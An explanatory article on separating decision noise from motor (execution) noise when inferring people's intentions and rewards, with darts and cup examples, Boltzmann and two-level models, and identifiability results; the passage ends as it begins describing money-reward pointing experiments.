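# Separating decision noise from motor noise in models of human behavior

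## Two sources of error in human behavior: choice and movement

People can fall short of their goals by choosing poorly or by moving inaccurately. Many models of human behavior represent both errors with a single random term, but one family of models uses a separate term for each. Decision noise is random variation in which goal, target or plan a person selects. Execution noise, or motor noise, is the random difference between the movement a person intended and the one they made.

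Suppose a player's dart lands in the 1, the scoring wedge just to the right of the 20 at the top of a dartboard. The player may have aimed at the 20 and thrown slightly wide, or may have miscounted the points left to finish the game, aimed at the 1 and hit it. Someone who sees only where the dart landed can't tell which target the player intended. Over many throws, however, the two kinds of error leave different patterns. Errors in movement scatter darts into the wedges next to the target, so a player who always aims at the 20 will hit a good many 1s and 5s. When the errors are in choice, the darts are spread among targets of similar value, which may be far apart on the board. The treble 19, for example, is worth 57 points, close to the 60 for the treble 20, but it is near the bottom of the board.

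Intent inference means estimating the target or goal behind an observed movement. It usually relies on Bayes' rule, which weighs each candidate goal by how common it is and how often it would lead to that movement. The result therefore depends on how accurate the observer thinks the person is. Suppose darts players in this position aim at the 20 on 95% of throws and at the 1 on the other 5%. A mediocre player hits the 1 on 15% of throws aimed at the 20 and on half of the throws aimed at the 1. If this player's dart lands in the 1, the probability that it was meant for the 20 is 0.95 × 0.15 / (0.95 × 0.15 + 0.05 × 0.5), or about 85%. An expert might hit the 1 on only 1% of throws aimed at the 20 and on 90% of throws aimed at the 1, which lowers the probability to about 17%.

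Reward inference means estimating what a person values from how they behave. Computer scientists call it inverse reinforcement learning, or inverse optimal control when the values concern movement, such as avoiding effort. Bobu, Scobee and colleagues (2020) point out in *LESS is More* that a robot working alongside people has to infer a person's goals and preferences in order to help, and then predict what the person will do next. Both steps require a model of how behavior follows from intent.

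The experimenter also faces a different problem from the person, a distinction that Schultheis, Straub and Rothkopf (2021) make in *Inverse Optimal Control Adapted to the Noise Characteristics of the Human Sensorimotor System*. The person estimates the state of the world and of the body from noisy senses, then acts on that estimate. The experimenter sees the resulting movement, but not the person's sensations, beliefs or motor commands.

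### The Boltzmann model of choice

The most common model of imperfect choice in this field is the Boltzmann model, in which the probability of an option grows with the exponential of its reward. Bobu and colleagues trace it to mathematical psychology. Under R. Duncan Luce's choice axiom of 1959, the probability of choosing an option equals its desirability divided by the summed desirability of all the options on offer. If desirability is an exponential function of reward, a rule associated with Luce and Roger Shepard follows. For a set of discrete options, with R(o) for the reward of option o, it reads

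P(o) = exp(β R(o)) / Σ exp(β R(o′)),

where the sum runs over every available option o′. This form is also known as a softmax. The number β, the rationality parameter, sets how closely choice follows reward. (Bobu and colleagues leave β out, which amounts to setting it to 1.)

If two options have rewards 2 and 1, a person with β = 1 picks the better one with probability e² / (e² + e¹), about 73%. At β = 3 this rises to 95%, and at β = 0 reward has no influence, so each option is equally likely. Only the difference between the rewards matters, so rewards of 102 and 101 would give the same results. Large mistakes are rarer than small ones under this rule, which is a large part of its appeal as a description of people.

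The formula can mislead an observer who applies it to outcomes that the person did not choose. Suppose that of 100 darts, 80 land in the 20 and 20 land in the 1. If the observer treats each landing place as a choice and sets β = 1, the estimated difference in reward between the two is the natural logarithm of 80/20, about 1.4. This moderate preference implies that the player sometimes aims at the 1. But a player who aimed at the 20 every time could have produced the same counts. In that case, the ratio reflects the steadiness of the player's arm, and the preference for the 20 could be arbitrarily strong.

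Roboticists extended the model from a few separate options to whole trajectories, which are sequences of positions or actions over time. The reward depends on features such as the trajectory's length or distance from obstacles, and the trajectory's probability density is proportional to the exponential of that reward. Because trajectories form a continuum, the denominator is an integral over all possible trajectories instead of a sum. Bobu and colleagues list applications to mobile robots, autonomous cars and robot arms, for inferring what people want and predicting what they will do.

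They also show a problem the extension can cause. Suppose there are two equally good paths around an obstacle, one on the left and one on the right. The model gives each a probability of 0.5. If we add two equally good paths on the right, nearly identical to the one already there, each of the four gets 0.25. The predicted chance of going left has halved, although the left-hand path hasn't changed. This happens because Luce's axiom concerned distinct options, and a space of trajectories is full of near-duplicates.

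Applied directly to observed trajectories, the Boltzmann model uses a single noise parameter, β, to account for every departure from the best path. A person who heads for the wrong cup and a person whose hand trembles on the way to the right one both produce a trajectory with less reward. The model measures both errors by the reward lost and does not separately represent which movements are physically easy or hard for an arm.

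### What execution noise looks like

Research on the control of movement gives good reason to think that execution noise has its own structure. Its best-known property is signal dependence, meaning that the noise grows with the motor command, the signal that drives the muscles. Wolpert Lab's *Motor planning*, a page from a motor-control group at Columbia University, compares motor noise to the spread of darts around a bullseye and describes a theory, first published in 1998, based on this property. In the simplest form of signal-dependent noise, a person who issues a command of size u produces u plus a random error with standard deviation k|u|, where k is a constant. With k = 0.1, a command of 10 units has a typical error of about 1 unit, and a command of 20 has a typical error of about 2.

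The theory adds that people plan movements to limit the harmful effects of the noise. With signal-dependent noise, fast movements are less accurate because they need large commands, which bring large errors. Abrupt changes of speed also need large commands, so the best movements are smooth. If the noise were the same for every command, moving as fast as possible would be most accurate, because errors would have less time to build up. Schultheis and colleagues credit later models based on signal-dependent noise with explaining straight reaching paths, smooth speed profiles and the speed–accuracy trade-off.

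The physiological origin of this noise is less certain than its role in the models. It is usually attributed to the motor units, each of which is a nerve cell and the muscle fibers it drives. Nagamori, Laine and colleagues (2021), in *Force variability is mostly not motor noise*, simulated 200 motor units of a shin muscle, including how separate muscle twitches fuse into a steady pull as the nerve cells fire faster. In the simulation, motor-unit noise accounted for only a minor part of the variability measured in muscle force, and it did not explain why that variability grows with force. They attribute most of the variability to how the nervous system controls the muscle, including its feedback loops. They note that visual feedback and physical activity can change this variability.

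This result does not invalidate the measurements, and a model that only needs to reproduce the spread of errors can still use a signal-dependent noise term. But it is a reason for caution when applying a noise level measured in one task to another, because a change in visual feedback alone may alter that level.

Execution noise is also correlated over time, partly for mechanical reasons. A stray push early in a reach changes the hand's position and velocity, and that change persists until something corrects it. A model that treated the deviation at each moment as an independent error would count the same disturbance many times.

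The end points of successive movements can also be correlated. In *Random walk of motor planning in task-irrelevant dimensions*, van Beers, Brenner and Smeets (2012) asked six people to make 200 reaches to each of three line-shaped targets, without seeing their hand during the movement. Each line was 6 cm long, and only the hand's final distance from the line affected the score, not its position along it. For one representative person reaching to a line that pointed away from the starting position, the lag-1 autocorrelation, which is the correlation between the end point of each reach and that of the next, was 0.02 across the line and 0.81 along it.

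Two simple models make the finding easier to read. In the first, each planned aim point is a fixed average plus a new random error:

m(t) = m + r(t).

In the second, the error adds to the previous aim point, so that the aim wanders as a random walk:

m(t) = m(t−1) + r(t).

The high correlation along the line fits the second model. Across the line, the person sees the error after each reach and shifts the next aim to offset part of it, which cancels the drift. The size of the effect varied with the target. When the same person reached for an arc-shaped target around the starting point, the correlation along the target was only 0.12. Still, van Beers and colleagues found positive correlations in the irrelevant direction in all their tasks, which included large gaze shifts and rapid eye movements. An observer who saw such a person's end points drift along the line could easily mistake this for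 a change of preference.

### Correcting only what matters

The contrast between the two directions is an example of a wider rule about feedback. In *A Minimal Intervention Principle for Coordinated Movement*, Todorov and Jordan set out to explain why people reliably achieve their goals with movements that rarely repeat in detail. They showed that the best controller corrects a deviation from the average movement only if the deviation interferes with the task. Every correction takes effort and also adds noise, because motor noise grows with the size of the command. In older theories, by contrast, the brain plans one desired trajectory and then tracks it, which would mean correcting every deviation.

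Their mathematical argument rests on the optimal cost-to-go v(x), which is the total cost expected from state x onward if all later control is optimal. A deviation Δx is redundant if v(x + Δx) = v(x), meaning that it leaves the expected future cost unchanged. For a broad class of systems with signal-dependent noise and a quadratic penalty on effort, the optimal command depends on the slope of v. The command pushes the body toward states with lower expected future cost and is zero where v is flat.

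In one simulation, two points started 20 cm apart and had to stop at the same place, which could be anywhere. Across trials, the final gap between them stayed small, but the place where they met varied a lot. In another simulation, a point had to pass through two intermediate targets on an S-shaped route, and its path varied least at those targets. A companion paper, *Optimal feedback control as a theory of motor coordination* (2002), reports supporting experiments with people on a range of motor tasks.

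The single-noise model can partly account for this finding. A Boltzmann distribution over trajectories also spreads out in directions where reward is flat and narrows where errors reduce reward sharply, so it can reproduce the general shape of human variability without modeling the muscles. However, it does not explain why the spread grows with the motor command when the reward stays the same.

Feedback also means that an observer cannot recover a person's intention just by smoothing away the small movements. *Hierarchical Policy Learning via Spectral Decomposition* (Cao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested something close to this on a robot that had to insert a dart at the center of a circular target. The researchers split one successful demonstration into slow and fast components, removed progressively more of the fast ones and replayed the rest. The fast components contained the fine alignment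 that the task required. As these were removed, the robot still moved toward the target but inserted the dart off-center, and with only the slowest components left, it failed to make contact.

### Sensory, planning and execution noise

According to Franklin and Wolpert's review *Computational Mechanisms of Sensorimotor Control* (2011), noise enters at every stage between seeing a target and reaching it. Sensory noise affects a person's estimate of where things are, and *Posture dependent factors influence movement variability when reaching to nearby virtual objects* includes errors about both the hand and the goal in this category. Planning noise arises as the brain turns those estimates into a motor command. Execution noise, in the narrow sense used by physiologists, arises as nerves and muscles carry out the command.

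Planning noise and execution noise affect learning differently. According to *Motor learning is optimally tuned to the properties of motor noise* (2009), people correct an error by adjusting the plan for the previous movement. That plan contains the planning noise but not the execution noise, so planning noise can build up from one movement to the next.

How much each stage contributes is still an open question. Fitts' law, the finding that movements take longer when the target is smaller or farther away, is one of the main pieces of evidence for signal-dependent noise. *High-fidelity musculoskeletal modeling reveals that motor planning variability contributes to the speed-accuracy tradeoff* argues that this noise is only part of the explanation and that planning also contributes, citing recordings from the motor cortex of monkeys that reached to large and small targets.

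These physiological stages do not correspond exactly to the division between choice and movement. A player may want to hit the 20 while the player's brain prepares a throw that would land a centimeter to the right of it. A model with a short list of possible targets would count that centimeter as execution noise, along with muscle tremor, because the goal has not changed. *Quantifying Motor Task Performance by Bounded Rational Decision Theory* instead treats planning as a noisy choice of aim point, then adds Gaussian execution noise. The experimenter observes only the final end points. Either division can be reasonable, but an estimate of "decision noise" is hard to interpret without knowing which errors it includes.

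The task used can sometimes remove the ambiguity. *Predicting explorative motor learning using decision-making and motor noise* applies the same model of choice to two versions of a problem. In one, people clicked cells in a grid and could hit exactly the cell they wanted. In the other, they made reaching movements, and the model added motor noise at a level the researchers had measured separately for each person.

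### Choosing a movement under uncertainty

A sensible person takes their own movement error into account when making a choice, and Bayesian decision theory describes how. In Franklin and Wolpert's account, the theory has two parts. The first, Bayesian statistics, covers how a person estimates the state of the world and of their own body. They combine sensory information with expectations from experience, giving more weight to whichever is more reliable. The second, decision theory, covers what to do with the estimate. The person should consider where each possible movement might end up, given uncertainty about the world and their own accuracy, and choose the movement with the best average outcome.

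Darts again provide a simple example if we ignore doubles and trebles and assume that a player hits the chosen bed with probability p and otherwise lands in either neighboring bed equally often. The neighbors of the 20 are the 1 and the 5, which average 3 points, and those of the 19 are the 3 and the 7, which average 5. Aiming at the 20 therefore earns 20p + 3(1 − p) points on average, and aiming at the 19 earns 19p + 5(1 − p), so the 20 is the better target only if p is above two-thirds. A weaker player who aims at the 19 may care about points as much as anyone else, but an observer who left accuracy out of the model would mistake this sound decision for an error or an unusual preference.

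The theory assumes that people know how accurate they are. In pointing tasks that place a penalty area beside the target, people shift their aim away from the penalty and score close to the most their accuracy allows. But Zhang, Daw and Maloney (2013), in *Testing Whether Humans Have an Accurate Model of Their Own Motor Uncertainty*, point out that someone who badly misjudges their own errors could do nearly as well in these tasks. When they asked trained participants which of two targets would be easier to hit, almost everyone chose as if their errors were equally large in all directions, although everyone's errors were larger vertically than horizontally. A darts player who is overconfident in this way might keep aiming at the 20 when aiming at the 19 would score more on average. Because this mistake would recur on every throw, it would be neither decision noise nor execution noise.

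## The two-level model and when it can be fitted

The two-level model treats an action as two random steps. A person selects a target t, and the movement then lands at a point x near it. An observer sees x but not t, so they must consider every target the person might have chosen. Archibald and Nieves-Rivera (2024) developed this model in *Estimating Agent Skill in Continuous Action Domains* to estimate how well someone chooses targets and how precisely they hit them.

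### The likelihood of an observed action

The simplest assumption about the movement is that its error is Gaussian, with mean zero and standard deviation σ. The probability density of landing at x after aiming at t is then

P(x | t, σ) = Normal(x; t, σ²) = exp(−(x − t)² / 2σ²) / √(2πσ²).

The choice of target depends on what each one is worth to this particular person. If R(x) is the reward for landing at x, the expected reward of aiming at t is an average over all the places the movement might end up:

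V(t, σ) = E[R(t + ε)], where ε is the execution error.

The standard deviation σ belongs in V because the best target depends on accuracy, as it did for the darts player choosing between the 20 and the 19. *Path integrals and symmetry breaking for optimal control theory* (Kappen, 2008) gives the example of a spider walking home from a bar. A sober spider should take the shortest route, which crosses a narrow bridge. A drunk spider sways and might fall into the water, so it does better to walk around the lake, even though its preferences have not changed.

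A softmax with rationality parameter λ turns these expected rewards into choice probabilities:

P(t | σ, λ) = exp(λV(t, σ)) / Σ exp(λV(t′, σ)),

where the sum runs over all available targets t′. To get the probability of the landing point alone, we multiply the chance of selecting each target by the density of landing at x from there, and add up the results:

P(x | σ, λ) = Σ P(t | σ, λ) × Normal(x; t, σ²), summed over t.

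This is the two-level likelihood, which assumes that λ affects x only through the target. If the person can aim anywhere, the sum becomes an integral, which Archibald and Nieves-Rivera approximate with a fine grid of targets. For a series of independent actions, the likelihoods multiply. Once an observer has values for σ and λ, Bayes' rule also gives the probable intent behind a single action, because P(t | x) is proportional to the term for t in the sum.

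A wide spread of landing points could come from an unsteady hand or poor choices, so an observer who fixes one parameter at the wrong value will tend to get the other wrong too. Archibald and Nieves-Rivera's estimator, JEEDS, therefore keeps a joint probability distribution over σ and λ and updates it after every action.

For simplicity, they also assume that errors average to zero and have the same spread for every target, that people know their own σ, and that neither kind of skill changes during the observations. Signal-dependent noise contradicts the constant spread, and the misjudgments Zhang and colleagues found contradict the assumption that people know σ. An observer can allow for such misjudgment by computing V from the spread the person believes they have, while keeping the true spread in the Gaussian. That adds another parameter to estimate from the same landing points.

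Nieves-Rivera and Archibald (2024), in *Approximate Estimation of High-dimension Execution Skill for Dynamic Agents in Continuous Domains*, relaxed two of the assumptions. They replaced the symmetric Gaussian with a general error distribution. On a dartboard, for example, a Gaussian with a full covariance matrix Σ needs three numbers: the variance of the horizontal error, the variance of the vertical error and the correlation between the two errors. They also let skill change over time, as when a player tires. Their method keeps a large collection of guesses, each specifying values for execution skill and λ. After each action, it gives more weight to the guesses that made that action likely, and it occasionally replaces poor guesses with slightly altered copies of good ones.

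### From end points to trajectories

For a whole movement, a goal g takes the place of the target, and a sequence of positions x₁, …, x_N takes the place of the landing point. The likelihood keeps the same form,

P(x₁, …, x_N) = Σ P(g | λ) × P(x₁, …, x_N | g), summed over g,

and the second factor breaks up into one term for each step:

P(x₁, …, x_N | g) = P(x₁ | g) × Π P(xₙ₊₁ | x₁, …, xₙ, g).

Schultheis and colleagues factor the likelihood of reaching movements in this way, without the sum over goals. Each term depends on the whole path so far, not just the latest position, because earlier positions carry information about the person's hidden estimate of their hand's position.

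In Schultheis and colleagues' model, the next state of the body is

xₙ₊₁ = Axₙ + Buₙ + noise.

The matrix A describes how the limb moves without a command, and B describes the effect of the command uₙ. One part of the noise has a fixed covariance and another part grows with the command. The penalties for effort and for missing the target are in separate matrices.

A simplified case shows where the scatter gets its shape. Suppose the person sees the state exactly and corrects each deviation δ from the average path in proportion to its size, with a feedback matrix L. The covariance S of the deviations then changes from one step to the next according to

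Sₙ₊₁ = (A − BL) Sₙ (A − BL)ᵀ + Wₙ,

where Wₙ is the covariance of the noise that enters at step n. The body supplies A, B and the source of Wₙ. What the person cares about has an indirect influence, through the strength of the corrections and the size of the commands. Someone who valued accuracy more would correct harder or move more slowly, but could not make the noise disappear.

Arm dynamics also add up the noise in motor commands, so the variance of the path grows as the movement goes on, as *Practice reduces task relevant variance modulation and forms nominal trajectory* explains. Cao and colleagues used a simple model of drifting errors to imitate people steering a robot by remote control. They made each error a fraction ρ of the previous one plus a new random part,

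eₙ = ρeₙ₋₁ + εₙ,

with ρ between about 0.6 and 0.9 in their noisiest condition. At ρ = 0.9, a hundred successive errors carry about as much information on their average as five independent errors would.

### How the Boltzmann model sets the scatter

The single-noise model gives a trajectory ξ with cost C(ξ) a density proportional to exp(−βC(ξ)). To find the scatter this implies, we can expand the cost around the best trajectory ξ*. The slope there is zero, so for a small deviation δ

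C(ξ* + δ) ≈ C(ξ*) + ½ δᵀHδ,

where H is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the cost. The density is then proportional to exp(−½ δᵀ(βH)δ), which is a Gaussian with covariance (βH)⁻¹. The reward therefore dictates the shape of the scatter completely, and the arm plays no part unless the cost function happens to describe it.

The same link appears when the model applies to single commands. For linear dynamics and quadratic costs, *Probabilistic inverse optimal control for non-linear partially observable systems disentangles perceptual uncertainty* (2023) shows that the maximum-entropy policy, the step-by-step version of the Boltzmann model, produces a Gaussian command. The calculation that gives the optimal command also gives the covariance.

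Levine and Koltun (2012), in *Continuous Inverse Optimal Control with Locally Optimal Examples*, turned the Gaussian approximation into a method for reward inference. They expanded the reward around the trajectory a person had demonstrated, instead of around the best one. Apart from a constant, the log-likelihood is

½ gᵀH⁻¹g + ½ log|−H|,

where g and H are now the gradient and Hessian of the reward, and β is part of the reward's scale. Near a peak H is negative, so the first term penalizes any reward function that places the demonstration on a slope. The second term favors sharp peaks. A steeper reward function raises the second term but also raises the penalty for each departure from the peak, so the best-fitting steepness depends on how much the demonstrations scatter. For a person with a shaky hand, the method therefore infers a flat reward, as if they cared little about precision.

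Because the approximation uses only the neighborhood of the demonstration, it can learn from a driver who takes every turn perfectly but follows a slow route. Levine and Koltun count this as an advantage, since people may find it easier to give examples that are good locally than ones that are the best overall. But the choice of route is also evidence about decision noise, and their likelihood leaves it out.

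### An example with two cups

Suppose a person reaches for one of two cups on a line, the left one at 0 cm and the right one at 10 cm. The person loses 1 point per squared centimeter of distance from the center of the chosen cup, and the right cup is worth 2 points more than the left. The person always aims at the center of a cup and chooses between them with λ = 2. Execution noise lowers the expected reward of both cups by the same amount, σ², so the difference in value stays at 2. The probability of choosing the right cup is therefore 1 / (1 + exp(−2 × 2)), or about 98%, for any σ.

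Suppose an observer knows the penalty for missing and uses the single-noise model to infer the difference in value. The penalty for landing at x is (x − c)², where c is the position of the cup. The penalty's second derivative is 2, so the model predicts a variance of 1/(2β) around each cup.

If the hand scatters by 0.5 cm, the variance is 0.25 and β must be 2. The person chooses the right cup 98% of the time, a log-odds of 4. In this model the log-odds equal β times the difference in value, so the observer concludes that the right cup is worth 4 / 2 = 2 points more. That is correct because this amount of scatter happens to match the decision noise.

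If the hand scatters by 2 cm, the variance is 4 and β must be 0.125. The choices have not changed, so the log-odds are still 4, but the observer concludes that the right cup is worth 4 / 0.125 = 32 points more. The observer reasons that someone who cares so little about missing must have a very strong preference to choose so consistently.

The two-level model avoids this error but needs extra information. From the choices alone, the observer can infer only that the product of λ and the difference in value is 4. If the observer added a bonus of 3 points to the left cup, the person would choose that cup 88% of the time, and the log-odds in favor of the right cup would fall from 4 to −2. A fall of 6 for 3 points means λ = 2, so the right cup was originally worth 2 points more than the left and is worth 1 point less after the bonus. The single-noise observer, with a difference of 32 and β = 0.125,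 would have predicted that the person would still choose the right cup 97% of the time.

The model can also help to infer intent. Suppose the hand with a scatter of 2 cm lands at 4 cm, closer to the left cup. The ratio of the two Gaussian densities is

exp(−(4 − 10)² / 8) / exp(−(4 − 0)² / 8) = exp(−2.5),

which favors the left cup by about 12 to 1. But the person's preference favors the right cup by exp(4), or about 55 to 1. Together they give odds of exp(1.5), so the person meant to reach the right cup with probability 0.82. For a hand with a scatter of 0.5 cm, the same landing point would make the left cup all but certain.

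The single-noise observer who inferred a difference of 32 points would also arrive at 0.82, because 0.125 × 32 gives the correct log-odds of 4. The errors in the reward and β cancel out as long as the situation stays the same, but not when information about value comes from elsewhere. If someone told this observer that the true difference was 2 points, and the observer kept β at 0.125, the probability that the person meant the right cup would drop to about 10%. The two models can therefore lead to the same inferences about intent but very different inferences about reward, or very different predictions for a new situation.

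### When the two models coincide

For some control problems, a Boltzmann distribution over trajectories is also an exact description of noisy movement. Kappen studied systems of the form

dx = (b(x) + Bu) dt + dξ,

where b(x) is the drift without control, u is the command and dξ is a random disturbance with covariance ν dt. Effort costs ½uᵀRu per unit of time, and the costs of being in a bad place or ending in one can take any form. Kappen showed that the equation for the best control becomes linear if, for some positive number τ,

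ν = τBR⁻¹Bᵀ.

The condition ties the covariance of the noise to the cost of control. To see why this leads to a Boltzmann model, take B to be the identity matrix. Without any control, random disturbances produce a path with a probability proportional to

exp(−½ ∫ (ẋ − b)ᵀ ν⁻¹ (ẋ − b) dt),

since large pushes are rarer than small ones. Under Kappen's condition, ν⁻¹ equals R/τ. The exponent is then −1/τ times the effort that a controller would need to produce the same path on purpose. Adding the other costs gives a total cost S, and each path has a weight of exp(−S/τ). This is a Boltzmann model with β = 1/τ, and the optimally controlled system produces exactly this distribution of paths.

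Some value of τ always satisfies the condition in one dimension, but the condition is restrictive in several dimensions. Kappen points out that the control cost must be low in noisy directions and high in quiet ones, and that control is impossible in directions without noise. *The response field approach to path integral control* (2026) allows the noise and the control cost to vary over time, but the two must stay in proportion at every state and moment. There is no clear reason for a human arm to meet this condition. Kappen's derivation also requires noise that does not depend on the command, which rules out signal-dependent noise.

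Linearly solvable Markov decision processes are a related class of problems with discrete states. The probability of moving to a state is its probability under the passive dynamics (what would happen without control) multiplied by the exponential of that state's value. According to *An Algorithmic Perspective on Imitation Learning* (2018), Dvijotham and Todorov used this relationship in 2010 to estimate values directly from observed transitions, without repeatedly solving the control problem. In continuous spaces, however, the value function can be harder to approximate than the reward function.

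Even where Kappen's condition holds, the resulting distribution describes someone whose movements are noisy but whose judgment is flawless. Routes vary because a good controller doesn't spend effort correcting noise that may turn out to be harmless. Far from the lake, the spider has no reason to steer left or right, since it may drift to either side by chance, so it delays the choice until it is closer. An observer could easily mistake this sensible delay for indecision. Modeling a person who also chose routes inconsistently would still require a separate λ.

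### When the data cannot separate the noises

In the cup example, the person aimed at the exact center of a cup. Suppose instead that there is one goal at position c, a miss costs k points per squared centimeter, and the person may aim anywhere. The expected reward of aiming at t is

V(t, σ) = −k(t − c)² − kσ².

The term kσ² is the same for every target, so it cancels out of the softmax. The aim point then has a density proportional to exp(−λk(t − c)²), which is a Gaussian with variance 1/(2λk). The landing point is the aim point plus an independent execution error, so it too is Gaussian, with mean c and variance

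σ² + 1/(2λk).

The landing points depend on σ, λ and k only through this sum. A variance of 4 is equally consistent with a person with σ = 2 who always aims at the center and a person with σ = 1 who chooses aim points poorly, with λk = 1/6. More landing points would give a more precise estimate of the sum but would not separate its parts. Any separate estimates of σ and λ from such data would come from the fitting program's prior assumptions.

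Physiologists have faced a similar ambiguity about where movement variability comes from. *Practice reduces task relevant variance modulation and forms nominal trajectory* describes work by Churchland and colleagues, who traced at least 30% of behavioral variability to premotor activity before the movement, and by van Beers and colleagues, who explained endpoint variability by execution noise.

### Four ways to separate them

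One remedy is to vary how much precision the task requires. If an experimenter changes the penalty k by a known amount and σ and λ stay the same, the variance of the landing points is linear in 1/k, with intercept σ² and slope 1/(2λ). For example, if the variance is 2 when k = 1 and 1.25 when k = 4, the only solution is σ = 1 and λ = 0.5.

The weak point is the assumption that σ stays the same. People may slow down when precision matters more, which reduces signal-dependent noise, so the experimenter has to control movement speed. The monkey recordings in *High-fidelity musculoskeletal modeling reveals that motor planning variability contributes to the speed-accuracy tradeoff* offer a more direct test. If execution noise alone explained the tradeoff, planning activity should have been equally variable for large and small targets, but the recordings suggest a difference. *Quantifying Motor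 Task Performance by Bounded Rational Decision Theory* treats the permitted reaction time as a limit on planning, which suggests that an experimenter could instead shorten the time for choosing without changing the time for moving.

Studies of perception also support varying the conditions, though they deal with a different pair of unknowns. *Inverse decision-making using neural amortized Bayesian actors* (Straub, Niehues and colleagues, 2024) considers people who tend to stop short of a target. They may expect targets to be near, or they may dislike overshooting. In simulations that also included motor noise, the estimates of expectation and cost were strongly correlated, and fixing either at its true value improved the estimate of the other. In another simulation, with a cost on effort, 45 trials at each of two levels of visual uncertainty separated expectation from cost better than 90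 trials at either level alone. Using two levels helps because people rely more on their expectations when they see poorly, while their costs stay the same.

Hahn, Wang and Wei (2026) proved in *Identifiability of Bayesian models of perception* that, with a single, small level of sensory noise, different cost functions can usually produce the same behavior if the person's expectations are adjusted to match. Data from several noise levels usually remove the ambiguity, even if the experimenter doesn't know how much each condition changed the noise. The ambiguity also occurs in real data. When Straub and colleagues fitted one person's attempts to produce a given force, different cost functions led to very different estimates of what the person expected. For one person sliding a virtual puck, the data were not enough to determine which cost function was best.

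A second remedy is to offer several goals whose difference in value is known. We can then estimate λ from choices between goals and use it to estimate σ² from the scatter around each goal. In the cup example, choosing the right cup 98% of the time for a known difference of 2 points means λ = 2. If the person could aim anywhere, that λ would add a variance of 1/(2λk) = 0.25 around each cup, so a total variance of 4.25 would leave σ² = 4 for execution. This calculation assumes that the same λ governs the choice of cup and the choice of aim point within it, which may not be true. The goals also need to be far enough apart. If the scatter were 5 cm, the landing points around the two cups would form one broad cluster, and separating them would take far more data.

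Calibration trials with a known target are the most direct remedy. If the experimenter tells people where to aim, each error is the difference between the target and the landing point, and σ is the standard deviation of those errors. Archibald and Nieves-Rivera call this the True Noise method and use it as a benchmark, since the target is usually unknown in practice. About 50 trials are enough to estimate σ to within roughly 10%.

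*Predicting explorative motor learning using decision-making and motor noise* measured motor noise in calibration trials, using participants' errors in direction and curvature as they traced visible paths five times each, within 0.7 to 1.5 seconds. The main task hid the target paths, so the measurement is useful there only if motor noise is the same with and without a visible path. The work of Nagamori and colleagues gives some reason to doubt this. Participants also make small errors of aim in the calibration trials, which this method counts as motor noise.

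The order of the trials can help as well, if errors in planning carry over from one movement to the next and errors in execution do not. *Neuromotor Noise Is Malleable by Amplifying Perceived Errors* uses a model of this kind for throwing. Let pₙ be the planned error on throw n and εₙ the execution error, so that the total error is eₙ = pₙ + εₙ. The thrower corrects a fraction B of each error, and new planning noise q enters every time:

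pₙ₊₁ = pₙ − Beₙ + qₙ₊₁.

Combining the two equations gives

eₙ₊₁ − (1 − B)eₙ = qₙ₊₁ + εₙ₊₁ − εₙ.

Each execution error appears in two successive values of this quantity, with opposite signs. If planning and execution errors are independent, the covariance of successive values is therefore −σ², and their variance is 2σ² plus the variance of the planning noise. A covariance of −1 and a variance of 3 would mean that both variances equal 1. (The throwing study makes a stronger assumption, that the two errors are fixed shares of one random draw, and estimates the shares by regression.)

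This remedy fails when people correct their errors by the ideal amount, unless B is already known. *Prediction and final temporal errors are used for trial-to-trial motor corrections* uses the correlation between successive errors to test whether people correct them by the right amount. With ideal correction the correlation disappears, much as it did across the line-shaped targets of van Beers and colleagues. The errors then look like independent noise, and an observer cannot work out the shares from them.

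Carry-over between trials also separates out only the errors that persist. The basic two-level model draws a new target from the softmax on every trial, so its choices are as independent across trials as its execution errors. To use the order of trials, an observer has to add an assumption about how aims persist, for instance that a person who aimed slightly to the right will do so again.

### Why behavior alone does not reveal reward

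All these remedies assume that people choose by a softmax and that their movements err equally in opposite directions. In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) asked what an observer could infer without such assumptions. They describe a person by a reward function and a planner, which contains all of the person's reasoning, biases and mistakes. A planner is any rule that turns a reward function into a policy, and a policy specifies what the person does in every situation. An observer who knows the policy perfectly must still split it into planner and reward.

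The split between planner and reward is never unique. Any policy is compatible with any reward function, because a planner could ignore the reward and produce that policy regardless. Someone who always reaches for the cup on the right might value nothing and act from habit, might be perfectly rational and value exactly what they do, or might hate everything they do and always choose what they like least. Any sensible explanation also has a counterpart that reverses both the reward and the planner and fits the same behavior.

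Watching the person in more situations doesn't help, because the mirror image makes the same predictions in all of them. More surprisingly, preferring simple explanations doesn't help either. Armstrong and Mindermann measure an explanation's simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. Once a program contains the policy, it needs only a little more code to produce the habit explanation, or the explanations in which people love or hate whatever they do. All three are therefore close to the minimum length for any explanation that fits, provided the programming language can express these operations briefly. Reversing a sensible explanation also adds very little code, little more than two minus signs.

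Armstrong and Mindermann also conjecture that the sensible explanation is much longer than the absurd ones. It would have to include, for example, how far an irrelevant number sways what people will pay for chocolate, and why the effect is weaker for wine. An assistant that knows nothing about the true reward could do very badly in practice, because for any policy it follows, there is some reward function under which its loss is at least half of the worst possible loss.

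The two-level model avoids this result by assuming that λ is positive. Only the product of λ and V enters the softmax, so without this assumption the choices would also fit a person with λ = −2 for whom the right cup is worth 2 points less, who would also choose it 98% of the time. The bonus of 3 points cannot replace the assumption, because it shows that λ is 2 only if the person wants points. If the person wanted to avoid points, the same choices would mean λ = −2. Armstrong and Mindermann call such assumptions normative assumptions, because they concern what counts as reasonable behavior and observation cannot supply them. They note that people often agree about each other's preferences and mistakes, which suggests that people share many of these assumptions.

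The theorem does allow planners that no psychologist would take seriously, and Armstrong and Mindermann hope that a few modest assumptions will be enough to infer the rest from data. The two-level model makes quite strong assumptions, and when they are wrong, they distort the model's estimates. The overconfident darts player, for example, may seem to have a low λ or odd preferences among targets.

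*Inverse Decision Modeling* (Jarrett, Hüyük and van der Schaar, 2021) proposes that researchers explicitly state which parts of a model they impose as a standard and which parts they learn from behavior. In the cup example, an observer could impose the value of each cup and the penalty for missing, then estimate λ and σ. Or they could take σ from calibration trials, impose a value for λ and estimate the value of each cup. Without the bonus or some other known reward, the landing points cannot determine both λ and the value of the cups.

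## Pointing at targets for money

When an experimenter pays people according to where they touch a screen, the experimenter knows the reward for every landing point, which removes one unknown from the two-level model. Trommershäuser, Maloney and Landy ran an early experiment of this kind in 2003, which Zhang and colleagues describe. Participants had to touch a green circle quickly. It had a radius of about 9 mm, and a red circle of the same size either overlapped it or just met its edge. Touching the green circle earned 100 points, and touching the red one cost 100 or 500 points, depending on the condition. A touch in the overlap counted as both, and a touch outside the circles earned nothing. Because the movements were fast, the touches scattered around the aim point in a Gaussian cloud that was about equally wide in every direction. (The aim point is the target t of the two-level model.)

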